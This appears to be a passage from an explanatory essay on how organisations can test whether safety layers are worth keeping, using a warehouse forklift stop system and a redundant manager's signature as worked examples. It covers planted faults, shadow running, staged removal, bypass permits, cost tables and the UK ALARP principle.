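If a company stops double-checking its invoices, it will probably notice the increase in mistakes while it can still correct them. If it switches off the forklift stop system, the first sign of trouble may be a forklift hitting someone. The company could switch the system back on in a minute, but it would have no warning to do so in time.

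Restoring a layer can also take much longer than removing it. The Pentagon's test office lost most of its civilian posts within a month, and seven months later it had regained only about a quarter of them. When specialists leave, a firm may lose knowledge that it can't easily replace.

### Tests that supply the answers

#### Planted faults

Airports test baggage screeners with software that occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that the weapon was not real. An organisation can similarly test a document reviewer by adding documents with known errors, and a machine's stop system by using a dummy.

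People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer who meets 20 planted errors in a week may perform better than usual. Spreading the errors over several months gives a more realistic result. Regular planted errors may also help by keeping reviewers more alert, but then the catch rate would fall if the tests stopped.

Someone testing a machine has to distinguish between errors it makes while working and parts that break later. If the forklift system detects a dummy in all 300 trials, its true chance of missing a person in those conditions is probably below 1 per cent. But 300 trials in one week are little help in predicting whether a wire will break in six months, so the firm also needs a yearly proof test.

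#### Shadow running

In shadow running, a system receives real information and records what it would have done, but doesn't act. A firm can use this to learn how many false stops a new safety layer would cause before any of them costs it money.

It can also compare an old version with a new one while the old version stays in control. Whenever the two disagree, someone reviews the recording and decides which was right. This is usually safer than shadow running with no active layer, because people remain protected throughout.

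A reviewer of shadow-running results might count a recorded stop as false because nobody was hurt, even though the danger was real. People usually jump clear of a forklift that fails to stop. Shadow running also can't show how people would have reacted if the system had acted. For instance, they might have trusted it and become less careful.

#### Staged removal

A firm can remove a layer from a few sites, keep it at similar ones and compare the results. Before starting, it should write down what it will measure, which result will end the trial and who has the authority to end it. Otherwise, managers who already benefit from the savings will decide whether the results are bad enough to end the trial.

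In 2019, Logan Water, an Australian water-services programme, tested five safety procedures. According to the project's own account, Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, the project concluded that risk cards were a waste of time and should be dropped. It kept permits to work, although it strongly associated them with clutter, and advised using them with caution. It also recommended removing generic material from inductions.

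Good evidence does not always change what a firm does. Rae once hoped that a controlled trial would give managers the confidence to abandon useless activities. He has since helped run trials that he thinks showed conclusively that some activities did not work, but the companies that supported the trials continued those activities.

Staged removal works for frequent errors, but it cannot show how much a layer that guards against a very rare accident is worth. Suppose a company with 20 warehouses switches off the stop system in ten of them for two years. If demands come once in 100 years at each site, there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody will be hit. An accident-free trial could rule out only demand rates above about one in seven years. To show that the system isn't worth its cost even when everyone's losses count, the company would have to show that demands are rarer than once in 212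 years. That would take about 640 warehouse-years without an accident, or 32 years with the system off in all 20 warehouses. If the engineers' estimate of once in 100 years is right, about six people would be hit in that time.

Counting near misses wouldn't solve the problem, because people step in front of forklifts just as often when the stop system is off. The firm has to test a safety layer like this with planted faults and rely on uncertain estimates of how often it is needed.

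#### Control of changes and bypasses

Chemical plants and refineries sometimes have to disable a safety device temporarily, for example to repair it. In a well-run plant, staff need written permission that states the reason, what will protect the plant in the meantime, and when the permission expires. They list every disabled device where the next shift will see it, and test each one after putting it back in service.

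The expiry time matters because people forget to end a bypass. If the forklift stop system stays bypassed for a week, its probability of failure on demand for that year rises from 0.01 to about 0.03.

Permanent changes need a similar procedure. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to assess any change that isn't a like-for-like replacement. The written procedure has to cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The industry learned the need for this from disasters such as the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. A chemical works there had replaced a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe without a proper design check, and the pipe failed.

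Other organisations could apply the same rule to staff and software. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to record what its second operator did for safety and what would replace that protection.

The procedure can itself become clutter. If changing a light bulb needs the same approval as changing a relief valve, people will stop reading the forms or find a way round them. Provan says that some firms extended permits from dangerous jobs to every job, and that workers then got quicker at filling them in and gave less thought to the dangerous jobs.

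### A stop system and a second signature

The forklift stop system has never prevented an accident, which is unsurprising because it is expected to be needed only once a century. Suppose the same warehouse also requires the maintenance supervisor and then the site manager to sign a form before a repaired forklift returns to work. The site manager has signed 6,000 of these forms in four years and never sent one back. Someone looking for savings would be equally unimpressed by the stop system's record and the site manager's.

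| Question | Stop system | Second signature |
|---|---|---|
| Which accident does it prevent? | A forklift hits someone after its own equipment fails | A forklift returns to work with a bad repair |
| What has it caught? | Nothing, with demands about once in 100 years | Nothing in 6,000 forms |
| What happened with planted faults? | It stopped for a dummy in all 300 trials | The manager signed all 20 faulty forms |
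| Does another layer do the same job? | No, as long as dust doesn't blind both sets of sensors | Yes, the supervisor reads the same form |
| Who bears the risk of removal? | Mostly people on the warehouse floor | Mostly people on the warehouse floor |
| Would a warning come before harm? | Probably not | Yes, if the firm keeps testing the supervisor |

#### Keeping the protection and removing the friction

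Raheemy and colleagues distinguish conditional clutter, which a firm can fix by doing the same activity better, from pure clutter, which is wasteful however well it is done. They recommend removing the waste from an activity before judging its value. For the stop system, that means first asking why it makes 500 needless stops a year, much as a designer should ask why workers want to bypass an interlock before making it harder to bypass.

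Suppose recordings show that 450 of the 500 false stops happen beside shiny metal racking, and a free software update lets the system ignore the reflections. The firm runs the update in shadow for a year while the old version stays in control. Staff spend two minutes reviewing each of the 450 disagreements, at a total cost of about $900, and find no person in any of them. A real demand is unlikely during that year, so the firm also pushes the dummy out from behind the racking, where the new software is most likely to miss a person.

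| Per year | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| False stops | 500 | 50 |
| Cost of false stops | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Purchase, spread over ten years | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Upkeep | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $70,000 | $43,000 |
| Firm's avoided loss | $29,700 | $29,700 |
| Net value to the firm | −$40,300 | −$13,300 |
| Net value counting everyone's losses | $78,500 | $105,500 |

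The update removes 90% of the false stops without changing the protection. But by the firm's figures, the system still costs $13,300 a year more than it saves.

That figure applies to a firm deciding whether to buy. If the warehouse already owns the system, it has spent the $200,000 and can't get it back by switching the system off. Before the update, switching it off would have saved $50,000 a year in upkeep and false stops, more than the $29,700 of losses the system avoids. After the update, switching it off would save only $23,000, so the firm is $6,700 a year better off keeping it on. The purchase price becomes a problem again when the system wears out and the firm must decide whether to replace it.

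The update also means that less liability is needed to make the system worth buying. The firm now gains from buying it if injured people can expect to recover more than about 11 per cent of their losses, down from 34 per cent. Engineers who reduce what a safety layer costs a firm therefore reduce the need for lawsuits and regulators to force firms to have one.

A British firm might not be free to remove the system even if its own calculation favoured removal. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says the duty to keep risks as low as is reasonably practicable, or ALARP, prevents the regulator from accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". Bampton (2025), in slides on the rule, says relaxing control measures will be exceptional, for example when new evidence appears. Safety engineers use the term "reverse ALARP" for arguing that the money saved justifies removing existing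 protection. OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), written for the offshore oil and gas industry, has a section on avoiding it. This caution protects people from calculations made to justify a cut, but it may also make it harder to remove measures that do little for safety.

#### Removing the second signature

The second signature takes the site manager five minutes. At $60 an hour and 1,500 forms a year, that costs $7,500. Each forklift also waits for the signature, at an average cost of $10, which adds $15,000.

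A record of 6,000 forms without a rejection does not prove that the site manager's signature is useless, because the supervisor might have caught every mistake first. To test this, the firm deleted the brake test result from 20 forms that the supervisor had signed. The site manager signed all 20. The manager would probably catch fewer than 14 per cent of such mistakes. The firm kept the forklifts out of use until it had corrected the forms.

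Without a second signature, the supervisor might become careless, or might become more careful because nobody else will check. The firm can find out which before anyone gets hurt. It plants 20 errors among the forms that reach the supervisor, who catches 17. It then drops the second signature at one warehouse for three months and repeats the test, having agreed beforehand to restore the signature if the supervisor catches fewer than 14. A supervisor who was as careful as before would have about a 2 per cent chance of scoring that low.

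If the supervisor passes, the firm can drop the signature elsewhere and save up to $22,500 a year at each similar warehouse. It could spend part of the saving on a check that does not depend on the form. For example, the site manager could drive one in ten of the repaired forklifts and test the brakes, choosing those with the most serious brake repairs, just as a firm might review only the riskiest of an AI system's letters. At 15 minutes each, these tests would cost $2,250 a year in the manager's time and could reveal a bad repair that the supervisor had recorded as good.
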